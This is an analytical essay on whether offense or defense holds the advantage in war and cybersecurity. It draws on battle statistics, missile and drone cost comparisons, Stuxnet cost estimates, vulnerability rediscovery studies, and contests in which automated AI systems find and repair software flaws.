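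People who think there are many balances can accept that all the physical asymmetries affect the cost of attack. They deny that facts common to every conflict can determine who has the advantage in a particular one, because geography, alliances and (as Stephen Biddle stresses) the way armies use their forces also matter. A big enough asymmetry could still overwhelm these differences. If a new technology made attacking a thousand times cheaper everywhere, offense would have the advantage both where attackers previously had to outspend defenders 3:1 and where they had to outspend them 300:1.

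### Why the middle can be the worst place

Most writers on both sides assume that a shift toward offense makes the world worse. Bressler and colleagues challenge this with a model of two identical states. Each state decides how much to spend on arms, sees what the other has chosen, and then decides whether to attack. Arms are useful only for deterring or winning a war. If neither state attacks, they face the same choices in the next period. A war permanently eliminates the loser, and the winner takes the loser's resources and no longer needs arms.

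The attacker's chance of winning is

p = mA / (mA + D)

where A and D are the arms of the attacker and the defender, and m measures offensive advantage. If m is 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance, which is a cost ratio of 3.

When m is low, a small army is enough to deter attack, and both states can spend nearly all their resources on other things. As m rises, deterrence takes more arms, so peace costs more. Eventually neither state can afford enough arms to deter the other, and war follows.

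Once offense has the upper hand, however, making it even stronger leaves the states better off on average. One reason is that they spend less on arms, because extra arms matter less when the attacker already has a large advantage. If both sides have equal arms, adding 1% to the attacker's raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points when m is 1 but by only 0.08 points when m is 10. Another reason is that wars are shorter. In the model, each military operation has a 1/(m + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, which leads to another operation. A war takes 11 operations on average when m is 0.1, two when m is 1, and 1.1 when m is 10.

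A strong defensive advantage is still the best case, and a strong offensive advantage is second best. The worst outcomes are in between, where peace requires a lot of arms and wars are large and long. Bressler and colleagues illustrate this with Napoleon's campaigns. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. For his 1812 invasion of Russia, where distance and poor farmland helped the defenders, he assembled 685,000 men and lost most of them to death, desertion or capture.

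They also point to Japan, where warlords fought for more than a century until professional armies and siege cannons made it possible to conquer the whole country. A long peace began after 1600. But Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified Japan by 1590, was left with a huge idle army and sent it to invade Korea in 1592, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

The model measures welfare by adding up both states' payoffs, and the loser's payoff is zero from then on, so the total can be good even if one of the two societies ends. Bressler and colleagues add that their model leaves out the danger of a bad regime taking over everything, and that leaders have often started long, ruinous wars because they overestimated offense. Their result is compatible with a strong physical advantage for attackers and contradicts only the assumption that a stronger advantage must leave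 everyone worse off.

The result doesn't apply if war is so destructive that even certain victory is worse than peace, because then neither state attacks, however strong offense is. Bressler and colleagues think nuclear weapons may have put much of the world in this position, although their model ignores accidents and the dangerous period while a country is still building its arsenal. Weapons that make destruction easy can therefore discourage war, but only among attackers who care about the losses they would suffer.

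## Military evidence on whether deadlier weapons favor the attacker

If easier destruction favors attackers, attacking armies should have won more often, or needed smaller forces to win, as weapons became deadlier. Data on hundreds of battles since 1600 allow a rough check of this prediction.

### Deadlier weapons, emptier battlefields

Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, tried to measure how deadly weapons are. He and his colleagues developed a lethality index for a 1964 study for the US Army, according to the Dupuy Institute, which carries on his research. A weapon's score is an estimate of the casualties it could cause in an hour if people stood one to every square meter in front of it. Hand-to-hand weapons score 23 and a 17th-century musket scores 19. A machine gun from the Second World War scores about 5,000, a heavy artillery piece from the same war more than a million, and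 a one-megaton nuclear weapon about 700 million.

Soldiers are spread more thinly than one per square meter, and they have spread out further as weapons have improved. This table gives Dupuy's estimates for a typical army of 100,000.

| Period | Area the army occupied (sq km) | Total lethality of its weapons (millions) | Lethality per square meter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antiquity | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Napoleonic Wars | 20 | 5.5 | 0.27 |
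| American Civil War | 26 | 14 | 0.55 |
| First World War | 250 | 233 | 0.94 |
| Second World War | 2,750 | 1,281 | 0.47 |
| Arab-Israeli war of 1973 | 3,500 | 1,650 | 0.47 |

By 1973 an army's weapons were 825 times as lethal as in antiquity, but the army was spread over 3,500 times the area. The share of men lost per day of fighting fell. Around 1630, winning armies lost about 15% of their men in a day of battle and losing armies about 30%. American divisions lost about 13% per day of fighting in the Civil War, 4% in the First World War and 1.2% in the Second.

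War as a whole didn't become safer to the same extent, because battles that once lasted a day came to last weeks or months. American ground troops had annual casualty rates of 24% in the Civil War and 53% in 1918. Still, the index greatly overstates how much harm weapons do to people who can react to them.

### Four centuries of attacks

Dupuy's research organization also compiled 595 battles and recorded how often the attacker won and how often it had the larger force.

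| Period | Battles | Attacker won | Attacker had the larger force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1699 | 47 | 77% | 36% |
| 1700–1799 | 65 | 59% | 40% |
| 1800–1859 | 55 | 56% | 44% |
| 1860–1899 | 71 | 49% | 66% |
| 1900–1939 | 142 | 59% | 75% |
| 1940–1945 | 162 | 66% | 90% |
| 1967–1973 | 53 | 66% | 45% |

Attackers became less successful from the 17th century to the late 19th, even though they outnumbered their opponents more often. They did worst after the introduction of a pointed bullet for rifled muskets, which raised the infantry's effective range from under 200 meters to more than 1,000. Casualty rates roughly doubled. Attackers suffered most from the new bullet because they had to cross open ground under fire, while defenders could lie down behind cover.

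By the Second World War attackers were again winning two thirds of the time, but nine in ten of them had the larger force. Commanders usually attack when they expect to win, so attackers might win about 60% of battles whether attacking was easy or hard. The share of attackers with superior numbers is probably a better measure of how hard attacking was, and its rise suggests that attacking had become harder.

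The samples are uneven, however. Most of the First World War battles were American attacks on tired German units near the end of the war. In most of the Second World War battles, the Germans were defending against larger Allied armies. The last group includes many attacks by outnumbered Israeli forces, which Dupuy rated about twice as effective per soldier as their opponents. The figures are poor evidence of a steady trend toward defense, but they don't support the idea that deadlier weapons have made attack easier either.

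### The three-to-one rule

An old military rule of thumb holds that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Christian (2019), in *An Examination of Force Ratios*, traces attempts to put such ratios on a scientific footing to the British engineer Frederick Lanchester, who published his "N-square law" in 1916. In a simple version, every soldier can fire at every enemy, and the two sides are evenly matched when

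A/D = √(d/a)

A and D are the numbers of attackers and defenders, d is the rate at which each defender puts attackers out of action, and a is the rate at which each attacker does the same to defenders. If cover makes each defender nine times as effective, attackers need three times as many soldiers as they would without it. If new weapons then make both sides ten times as deadly, d and a both rise tenfold and the attackers still need three times as many, though the battle ends sooner. In this model, a deadlier weapon helps attackers only if it increases their effectiveness by a larger factor than the defenders'.

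The US Army's 1976 field manual used the 3:1 ratio in at least five different ways, from small units to whole fronts, and also stated that attackers need at least 6:1 to overcome a defense. General William DePuy, who oversaw the manual, later wrote that the analysis behind it had produced a ratio of 2.6. The army chose 3 because it was "a good round figure".

In the 1980s the rule became part of a debate about whether NATO could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1982 that the Soviet side needed three to five times as many forces as NATO to overwhelm a defense, but could muster only about twice as many. Samuel Huntington replied that overall numbers mattered little, because the attacker could mass its forces where it chose. Joshua Epstein objected that the rule doesn't specify what to count, and used Dupuy's data to show that outnumbered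 attackers had won about half the time. Mearsheimer answered that the rule applies only to attempts to break through a defended front, and that many of the battles Epstein cited were of other kinds. He also questioned Dupuy's data. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Dupuy defended his research in a final article, and the journal's editors then closed the debate.

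The Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019) tests the army's current reading of the rule, that an attacker with three times the defender's force has an even chance of winning. This table combines some of the report's categories for 570 engagements from 1904 to 1991, leaving out limited attacks.

| Attacker's force as a multiple of the defender's | Engagements | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
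| Under 0.5 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 62 | 52% |
| 1 to 1.49 | 133 | 62% |
| 1.5 to 1.99 | 108 | 66% |
| 2 to 2.49 | 49 | 80% |
| 2.5 to 2.99 | 48 | 83% |
| 3 to 3.99 | 69 | 72% |
| 4 to 5.99 | 55 | 73% |
| 6 to 7.99 | 17 | 88% |
| 8 or more | 19 | 100% |

Attackers had an even chance of winning at roughly equal strength. But commanders with equal forces tend to attack when they have something else in their favor, such as surprise, better troops or air support, so defenders could still have an advantage. Attacks ordered at random would succeed less often. Mearsheimer's narrower rule about breakthroughs could also be true, since the table mixes different kinds of attack. The force ratios leave out what it cost to assemble the forces for each engagement, so they are not the attacker-to-defender cost ratio.

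The success rate also dips at force ratios between 3 and 6, where attackers should have won more often. Christopher Lawrence, who directs the institute, attributes this to the many other influences on a battle, including terrain, surprise and human factors. Force ratios predict outcomes better within a single campaign, where these influences probably vary less.

### How armies use their weapons

Stephen Biddle thinks that how armies fight matters more than their size or the quality of their equipment. In a 2004 book he argued that by 1914 firepower had become so deadly that moving large numbers of troops in the open was suicidal. The armies that coped best adopted what he calls the modern system. Their soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and advance in small groups while others fire at the defenders to keep them under cover. Infantry, tanks and artillery work together to offset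 one another's weaknesses, an approach called combined arms. Commanders keep reserves and defend in depth instead of along a single line.

If Biddle is right, deadlier weapons widen the gap between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that haven't, but change little when both sides have.

Biddle's evidence includes three campaigns that seem to favor explanations based on numbers or technology, according to *Transformation*, the Ashbrook Center's review of his book. In the spring of 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines on the Somme, although most people think the weapons of the time made trenches almost impossible to break. In July 1944 the British failed to break out of Normandy in Operation Goodwood, despite having far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq with very few losses. Biddle also used statistics and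 computer simulations, and the reviewer reports that his theory beat its rivals in every test.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the closest forecast of American losses was more than twice the actual number, and most forecasts were more than ten times too high. Biddle blames these errors on the practice of counting weapons without considering how well each side would use them.

Analysts often judge skill after they know who won, which weakens explanations based on skill. Dupuy estimated that 100 German soldiers were worth about 120 from the Western Allies in both world wars, but he worked out such scores partly from the casualties each side inflicted, so the scores can't serve as independent evidence of what caused those casualties. Biddle's approach is better in this respect, because historians can establish whether troops dispersed or used cover without looking at the result.

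His argument also explains why lethality by itself doesn't favor attackers. Deadly weapons do the most harm to exposed troops, and attackers usually have to move more than defenders. The modern system gives attackers a way to advance under fire, but it's slow and complicated, and many armies never learn it.

### Tests across many wars

An army can win most of its battles and still lose the war, so the outcomes of whole wars matter too. In *Is War Rational?*, Lindley and Schildkraut looked at 79 wars between states from 1815 to 1991. They mostly treated the side that wanted to change the status quo as the initiator, and averaged the outcomes recorded in two databases. Initiators won 73% of the wars up to 1900 and 43% of those afterwards. They won 33% of the 23 wars after 1945.

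The decline doesn't depend on how Lindley and Schildkraut identified the initiator. Under four other combinations of definitions, initiators' success rate was 56% to 75% up to 1900 and 38% to 53% afterwards. But Lindley and Schildkraut also cite a study by Wang and Ray of wars involving great powers, in which initiators won 74% of the time in the 19th century and 67% in the 20th, compared with 52% to 56% from the 16th century to the 18th.

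Lindley and Schildkraut take the decline as a sign that leaders increasingly miscalculate. It could also mean that conquest became harder and leaders were slow to notice. Either way, initiators didn't win more often as armies went from muskets to missiles. Alliances seem to have mattered a great deal. Initiators with at least three times their target's power won 72% of the time if no other country joined in, but only 25% of the time if one did. (The second figure comes from just eight wars.)

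Other studies test whether wars are more common when offense has the advantage, as Jervis's theory implies. In *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, Fearon found mixed support. Neighbors fight far more often than distant states, which fits the theory because distance helps defenders. But European wars were more frequent and bloodier from 1648 to 1789, when they tended to be long contests of attrition, than from 1815 to 1914, when they tended to be short and decisive. He suggests that strong offense makes war more dangerous for the rulers who start it, because they might lose everything in a single campaign. When offense is weaker, they can fight over a frontier province without much risk to the capital.

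The result of such a test depends on what counts as part of the offense-defense balance. In his dissertation, Van Evera found that war in Europe after 1815 followed the balance closely. Fearon objects that nearly all of this result comes from counting alliances, particularly whether Britain was willing to oppose an aggressor. It is reasonable to think that countries fight less when their neighbors deter them, but that shows little about weapons.

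Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-defense theory*, tested the theory statistically on wars and lesser military disputes. Their results cast doubt on it and gave more support to some rival theories. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, found that the lengths of wars from 1817 to 1992 went against the theory's expectations. He concludes that arms races and fear of attack should be less severe under offense dominance than the theory's supporters assume. If Nilsson is right, the length of a war may be a poor guide to the offense-defense balance, which would weaken Fearon's findings.

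These studies are mainly about what causes war, so they can't show whether attack is physically easier than defense. But they suggest that any general advantage for attackers is too small or too variable to show up clearly in two centuries of wars.

Fearon also warns against judging a weapon by its first successes. Germany worked out how to use tanks before its opponents did, and its victories in 1940 may have come more from that head start than from the tanks themselves. By the 1970s both sides in central Europe had thousands of tanks, and many analysts thought the defense had the advantage there.

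### The price of stopping a missile

Defense against long-range nuclear missiles is one of the best cases for a physical asymmetry in favor of attackers. In 1985 Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, said that missile defenses had to be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding defenses should cost less than adding the missiles needed to overcome them. Analysts call this comparison a cost-exchange ratio.

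The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that orbiting interceptors able to stop one or two North Korean missiles would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion to build and run for 20 years. The lower figure would have been $264 billion if launching satellites hadn't become cheaper. The US Air Force estimated in early 2024 that each of its new Sentinel missiles would cost about $160 million. Two missiles at that price would cost $320 million, about a five-hundredth of the lower estimate for the interceptors. North Korea's missiles presumably cost much less.

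The expense comes largely from the way satellites move. An interceptor in a low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, while a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so nearly all of the interceptors are too far away at any given moment. Because the attacker chooses the time and place of launch, the defender needs enough interceptors to cover every possible choice. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that countering ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors, or 1,600 for each missile.

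Interceptors on the ground are always in place, but they have to find a warhead in space among any decoys that come with it. The American system has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in slightly more than half of its tests. If each interceptor had a 57% chance of success and failures were independent, firing four would stop a missile about 97% of the time, and the 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 missiles. Assuming independence is generous, because a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool all four.

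Broader missile defense plans cost more. In May 2025, President Trump announced that Golden Dome, a shield for the whole United States, would cost $175 billion. That September, Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimated that it could cost between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion over 20 years, depending on which attacks it was supposed to stop.

Defenses against shorter-range weapons also tend to cost more than the attacks they defend against, but they often work. In April 2024 Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which reported that it and its partners had stopped 99% of them. The attack achieved very little. Reem Aminoach, a former financial adviser to the Israeli military, estimated that the defense cost more than $1 billion that night and the attack no more than a tenth of that.

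A cost-exchange ratio leaves out the value of what the attacking weapon would have destroyed. In 2023 American warships in the Red Sea were firing missiles worth about $2 million at drones that may have cost $2,000. But one of those warships costs around $2 billion, as much as a thousand of the missiles, so the navy had good reason to fire. The main danger was running out of missiles. Israel saves some interceptors by not firing at rockets headed for open country.

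Defenders must stop nearly every nuclear warhead, because if they stop 97 out of 100, the other three may still destroy three cities. They can't meet that standard against a large arsenal at any price they seem likely to pay, so offense dominates when the attacker only wants to destroy a city.

### Cheap drones and slow advances

An essay from the Hoover Institution claims that drones in Ukraine have destroyed massed tanks for "pennies on the dollar". The drones do seem very cheap. In February 2025, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, reported that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed, although 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets. At about $500 per drone, each hit costs $1,250 to $2,500. Even if disabling a tank took ten hits, the drones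 would cost at most $25,000, or roughly 1% of the price of a modern tank.

This leaves out the crews, the other drones that find the targets, and the missions that never take off. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone unit, wrote in 2025 that 43% of its flights hit their target. The rate fell to 20% to 30% when he included missions the team had to turn down. Most of the hits were on targets that other weapons had already struck.

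If easier killing also made conquest easier, Russia or Ukraine should have been advancing quickly. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, calculated in January 2026 that Russian troops had advanced an average of only 15 to 70 meters a day in their main offensives since early 2024. At 70 meters a day, an army needs almost four years to cover 100 kilometers. Russia took less than 1% of Ukraine's territory in 2025.

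One reason is that both armies have drones, and drones are most dangerous to people who have to move. Defenders can stay in cellars and trenches, while attackers have to cross several kilometers of ground that the other side watches constantly. Drones have therefore probably raised d more than a in Lanchester's equation.

Dispersion also makes it hard to exploit a success. Russian infantry now often advances in groups of two or three, which are harder to find and hit than a column of vehicles. But a few men on foot can't carry enough supplies or bring up enough heavy weapons to turn a gap into a breakthrough. The armies Dupuy studied also avoided losses by spreading out, but an attacker eventually has to bring troops together to hold what it has taken, since drones can kill the defenders of a village but can't occupy it.

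Drones are only part of the explanation, because both sides have also laid enormous minefields and neither has been able to control the air over the front. An article in War on the Rocks argues that drones have mainly substituted for capabilities the armies lack, and that they have produced stalemate instead of decisive maneuver. Fronts have still moved quickly where there were few defenders. Ukraine retook thousands of square kilometers around Kharkiv within weeks in September 2022. Its surprise attack on Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, when small drones were already widespread, captured around 1,000 square kilometers.

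Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, argued that people were exaggerating how much had changed. He accepted that armies would have to adapt, but thought the war made a weak case for a dramatic transformation. Drones have become far more important since then, so he may have underestimated how much they would change tactics. The slow advances in Ukraine still fit his argument that firepower inflicts heavy losses on exposed troops on both sides.

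Long-range drones are a different case because Russia uses them to damage cities and power stations, not to take ground. CSIS estimated in early 2025 that each of Russia's Shahed attack drones cost about $35,000 and that fewer than one in ten hit its target, which puts the cost of a hit at $350,000 or more. Ukraine has since built interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds one time in three, stopping a Shahed costs $9,000, about a quarter of what Russia paid for it. The exchange ratio would then favor the defender, unlike in the Red Sea.

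But countermeasures can become less effective as attackers adapt. The Financial Times reported that the share of Russian ballistic missiles that Ukraine intercepted fell from 37% in August 2025 to 6% in September, after Russia apparently changed how the missiles fly in their final seconds.

### Destruction without conquest

Nuclear weapons can make countries hard to conquer even though they make cities easy to destroy, because a country that is attacked can retaliate. Suppose a country has 200 warheads aimed at its enemy's cities. The enemy strikes first and destroys 95% of the warheads, and its missile defenses stop half of the remaining ten. The enemy has done extremely well by ordinary military standards, but it still loses up to five cities, and very few conquests would be worth that.

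Deterrence also reverses the one-gap argument. A defender who relies on retaliation needs only a few of its weapons to survive an attack, so the attacker has to find and destroy all of them, including those on submarines hidden in the ocean. Hiding submarines is much easier than protecting every city, which would require stopping every missile.

The advantage depends on how a country deploys its weapons. Fearon points out that nuclear weapons help the defense if they can survive a first strike, but would help the offense if, for example, they were on bombers crowded at exposed airfields. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones damaged or destroyed Russian strategic bombers at bases far behind the front. Russia could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack because it also has missiles on land and on submarines, but a country that relied on bombers alone might have felt pressure to use them before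 losing them.

Major powers have not fought a large war against each other since 1945, which Fearon counts as evidence that nuclear weapons favor defense in this sense. The evidence is only a correlation over a single period, and trade, alliances and memories of two world wars may also have helped prevent such a war.

Nuclear weapons have also done less to prevent limited attacks. Ukraine held part of Russia's Kursk region for months, and Russia used conventional troops, not nuclear weapons, to take it back. A nuclear threat is hard to believe when the stakes are a few border towns. Russia's arsenal probably also helped it attack Ukraine, because fear of nuclear war was one reason NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons but not their own armies. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which two sides that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer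 to fight smaller ones.

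## Cyber evidence on whether defenders can close gaps faster than attackers find them

Computer security tests the one-gap argument more directly than war does, because companies publish the flaws they fix and investigators can often tell when attackers first used one. The argument predicts that searches keep turning up flaws at the same rate, that different people rarely find the same flaw, and that attackers get in before defenders install a repair. There is evidence on all three predictions, but much less on what attackers and defenders spend.

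### What Stuxnet cost each side

The best-known cost estimate for a real cyberattack concerns Stuxnet, a program that the United States and Israel built to sabotage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It became public in 2010. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, estimates that the attackers spent hundreds of millions of dollars and that Iran spent only tens of millions on defense. By these estimates, the attackers spent roughly 10 times as much as the defender, which strongly favors defense.

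*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, an International Security policy brief by Slayton, explains that most of the money spent on Stuxnet went on intelligence rather than on getting into the computers. To damage the centrifuges covertly, the attackers had to know how Iranian engineers controlled the pressure inside them. Engineers seldom write such things down, so finding out took human spies. Even so, Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear program back by less than three months. Slayton concludes that breaking into information systems can be cheap but causing a precise physical effect is expensive, so nobody should claim that offense dominates cyberspace as a whole.

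Malone (2012), in *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*, a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, had reached the opposite result for the same attack. He estimated that the attack cost $4.7 million and the defense $34.3 million, a ratio of 0.14. The attack estimate covers a team of ten on ordinary government salaries for four years, computers, one $20,000 centrifuge to practice on, and 25% extra for secrecy, with no separate item for spies. For the defense, Malone put Iran's nuclear budget at about $440 million a year and assumed that 7.8% of it went on security, including physical protection, as at the American agency that looks after nuclear weapons. That agency spent only 0.26% of its budget on information security. If Iran did the same, its computer defenses cost $1.1 million a year and Malone's ratio rises to about 4.

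Slayton's estimate is easier to believe, because the attackers clearly needed expensive intelligence. But she says it is accurate only to within an order of magnitude, and she made it largely to show how uncertain such figures are. Lohn notes that cost estimates for offensive operations vary by a factor of a million.

In *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, Valeriano (2017) objected that Stuxnet is probably an outlier, an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security. He thought researchers could learn more from the many breaches that become public and from war games. Slayton replied that successful intruders rarely reveal their false starts, which are part of the cost of an intrusion. She had once asked an organizer of a National Security Agency exercise how many attempts it took to break in. The organizers didn't keep count, because doing so would have distracted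 the people making the attempts.

A ratio of 10 didn't protect Iran, either. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at about $10 billion a year. If a delay's value is proportional to its length, a three-month delay was worth $2.5 billion, several times what the attack cost. States with that much at stake will pay for an attack even when defense is far cheaper.

Simple disruption costs much less. In 2007 attackers flooded the websites of Estonia's government, banks and newspapers with traffic for about a month. Malone estimates that the attack cost $72,000 and that the defenders spent $30.5 million, a ratio of about 0.002. He inferred most of the second figure from American spending patterns, and much of that money would have gone to protection against other threats, such as data theft. The true ratio could be many times higher, but the attackers would still have spent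 far less than the defenders.

Malone also estimated that a typical defender spends $1.32 for each dollar a typical attacker spends. The ratio is much higher for all defenders together, who spend $131 for each dollar all attackers spend, presumably because far more organizations buy protection than there are attackers. This collective spending is a burden on society, but it doesn't mean that any one organization is easy to break into.

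### Whether the flaws run out

The reply that gaps run out depends on whether finding flaws leaves noticeably fewer of them. In the early 2000s it was reasonable to doubt this. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared the record of published flaws with a standard model from software engineering, in which each flaw has the same chance of being the next one found. The rate of discovery then falls as the supply shrinks:

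rate = N × b × e^(-bt)

N is the number of flaws at the start, b is how quickly people find them, and t is time. Suppose a program starts with 100 flaws and people find half of those remaining every two and a half years. They find about 24 in the first year and eight in the fifth.

Rescorla couldn't find a decline in the rate at which people found flaws in four widely used operating systems, and couldn't rule out that the rate was constant. When he pooled 1,391 flaws from many products, two curves fit the data, and in the more optimistic one the rate halved about every two and a half years, which is too slow to make much difference before many products are obsolete.

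He also asked when someone who finds a flaw should report it. A report leads to a repair, but it also alerts attackers. Let C_pub be the harm they do after the announcement, and C_priv the harm that attackers would do by finding the flaw themselves and using it quietly beforehand. If p is the chance that attackers would otherwise find it, reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only when

p > C_pub / (C_pub + C_priv)

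If quiet use would do $1 million of harm and public use $10 million, p has to exceed 91%. If people installed repairs fast enough that public use did only $100,000 of harm, p would only have to exceed 9%. The benefit of finding flaws therefore depends heavily on how quickly people install repairs.

*The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) challenged both halves of Rescorla's case. The database that Rescorla used often had the wrong dates for when a flaw entered a program and when someone found it, and it left out many flaws. Ozment traced the history of flaws in a single version of the operating system OpenBSD and found that the data fitted two models in which the supply of flaws was running down. Later work with Stuart Schechter, using more data, still showed a decline, but it began later and was slower than Ozment had first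 thought. OpenBSD's developers are known for their attention to security, so this is probably close to a best case. Ozment also found that people working independently had often discovered the same flaws in Microsoft products within a short time.

The most detailed evidence on such rediscoveries comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon 2017), a study by the research organization RAND. It describes a private research group's collection of 207 programs for exploiting flaws, built up between 2002 and 2016. RAND treated the group as a stand-in for a government agency. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and another quarter stayed unknown to the public for more than nine and a half years.

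In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7% of the flaws that the group was holding. Over 90 days the figure was 0.87%, and over the whole 14 years it was 40%, so a rediscovery rate means little without the period it covers. (A steady 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years, not 6.9. The yearly figure is a median, which a few years with many discoveries hardly affect.)

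Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. In their data, 12.7% of flaws had more than one discoverer, and the share ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For these two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure. Popular products attract many researchers, who may look in the same places at the same time, so it makes sense that they find the same flaws more often than a secretive group and the public do.

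Neither study measures quite the right thing. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND counted how often secret flaws became public, while critics of secrecy worry about how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and also keeps it secret. Two governments could hold the same flaw for years without affecting RAND's figures.

Low rediscovery rates support the one-gap argument for the period up to 2016. But Ablon gives two possible explanations for them, with different implications for the future. Flaws may be so dense that fixing one makes little difference, or they may be few but hard to find, in which case better tools could uncover most of them.

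AI could raise the rediscovery rate if automated tools find the same flaws more often than people do, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect. With a 50% chance of rediscovery each year, a secret flaw would last less than a year and a half on average. That would make stockpiles of flaws much less valuable. It might also make them more dangerous for a while because, as Lohn observes, attackers who expect to lose a flaw soon have a reason to use it now.

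### Days to attack and weeks to repair

A flaw that defenders have found but not fixed is still a gap. The security company Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and to five days in 2023. Organizations take much longer to apply fixes. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that they took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to use, and that about 8% were still open after a year.

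For some flaws, even a repair made immediately after publication would be too late. According to VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, 24% of the flaws whose first known attack came in 2024 were attacked on or before the day they were published. In 2025, the share was 29%.

These figures overstate how badly defenders are doing, because they cover only flaws that attackers use. The main public catalog added about 48,000 flaws in 2025, while VulnCheck counted fewer than 900 with a first known attack that year, equal to about 2% of the number added. From 2023 to 2025, the catalog's yearly additions rose from about 29,000 to 48,000, while Google's count of zero-days used in attacks fell from about 100 to 90. Investigators don't catch every attack, but if the supply of flaws limited attackers, we would expect Google's count to have risen with the catalog.

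Jason Healey, who studies cyber conflict at Columbia University, and his colleagues have proposed using system-wide trends in threats, vulnerabilities and consequences to judge whether defense is gaining on offense. Defense is doing better if attackers have to work harder, if software has fewer easy flaws, and if incidents do less damage. A rise in known flaws is ambiguous on its own, because it could come from worse software or from better searches.

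The median time that intruders spent inside a network before anyone noticed fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024, according to Mandiant. Some of that drop comes from criminals who announce themselves to demand a ransom, but defenders have also become better at detection. Yet the internet crime losses that people reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $16.6 billion in 2024. Most of these losses came from fraud, which often works by deceiving people without exploiting a software flaw. Total damage can therefore keep growing even as defenders get better at closing technical gaps.

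### Machines that find and repair flaws

In August 2025 the American military research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organizers planted 70 flaws in widely used open-source programs, and the entrants searched 54 million lines of code. Between them, the seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (77%) and repaired 43 (61%), up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted.

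The contest's finalists repaired about 80% of the planted flaws they found. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of the search for flaws, that rate is high enough that defenders eventually benefit as both sides increase their effort, though attackers still have some flaws to exploit. The technical work had also become cheap, at about $152 per task on average, and the systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a repair. But an organization gains very little from that speed if it then waits 55 days to install the repair.

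Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones, and combining the seven teams' results makes any one system look better than it was. The teams also faced no opponents trying to get in. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 matches that did include opponents. In each 15-minute match, two teams of AI agents each defended one computer and attacked the other team's identical one. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4. This table gives the results for the 46 teams.

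| Outcome | Share of teams |
|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other team's computer | 28.3% |
| Defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defending agent repaired a flaw and the team's services stayed fully available | 23.9% |
| The same, and no intruder got in | 15.2% |

Defense did significantly better than attack by the loosest standard. The difference was not statistically significant when defenders also had to keep services running or keep every intruder out. Balassone and colleagues take these results as evidence against the idea that AI inherently favors attackers.

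This evidence is fairly weak. With so few teams, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference between 28.3% and 15.2% runs from about 4 percentage points in the defenders' favor to 30 in the attackers' favor, so the study could have missed a large advantage for attackers. But the strictest standard is hard on the defenders, because a team that kept everyone out without repairing anything doesn't count as a success, and attackers failed to get in 72% of the time. The defenders started with full control of their own computers, while the attackers got only an address. Some of the researchers work for the company that develops the software the agents ran on, and the paper urges defenders to adopt tools of that kind.

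The most useful result may be that 54.3% of teams repaired a flaw but only 23.9% did so while keeping their services fully available, sometimes because an agent had broken something else. An attacking agent that makes a mistake can usually try again, but a company whose defensive system makes a similar mistake may have to shut down its website.

### Who gets the better defense

Lohn considered how AI might change dozens of features of cyber conflict and found no single answer to whether it will help attackers or defenders more. AI can repair old code, but it can also write a lot of new code that needs protection. AI agents can replace employees who fall for tricks, but attackers can trick the agents too. If a few AI systems write most of the world's software, the same weakness could appear in thousands of products, although developers could tell the systems to vary their code.

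CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, says defenders can benefit more than attackers if AI does defensive work reliably and defenders keep up with faster discoveries of flaws. Defenders would have the advantage because they control the networks and can delay and obstruct intruders. CSET thinks defenders are far from guaranteed to come out ahead.

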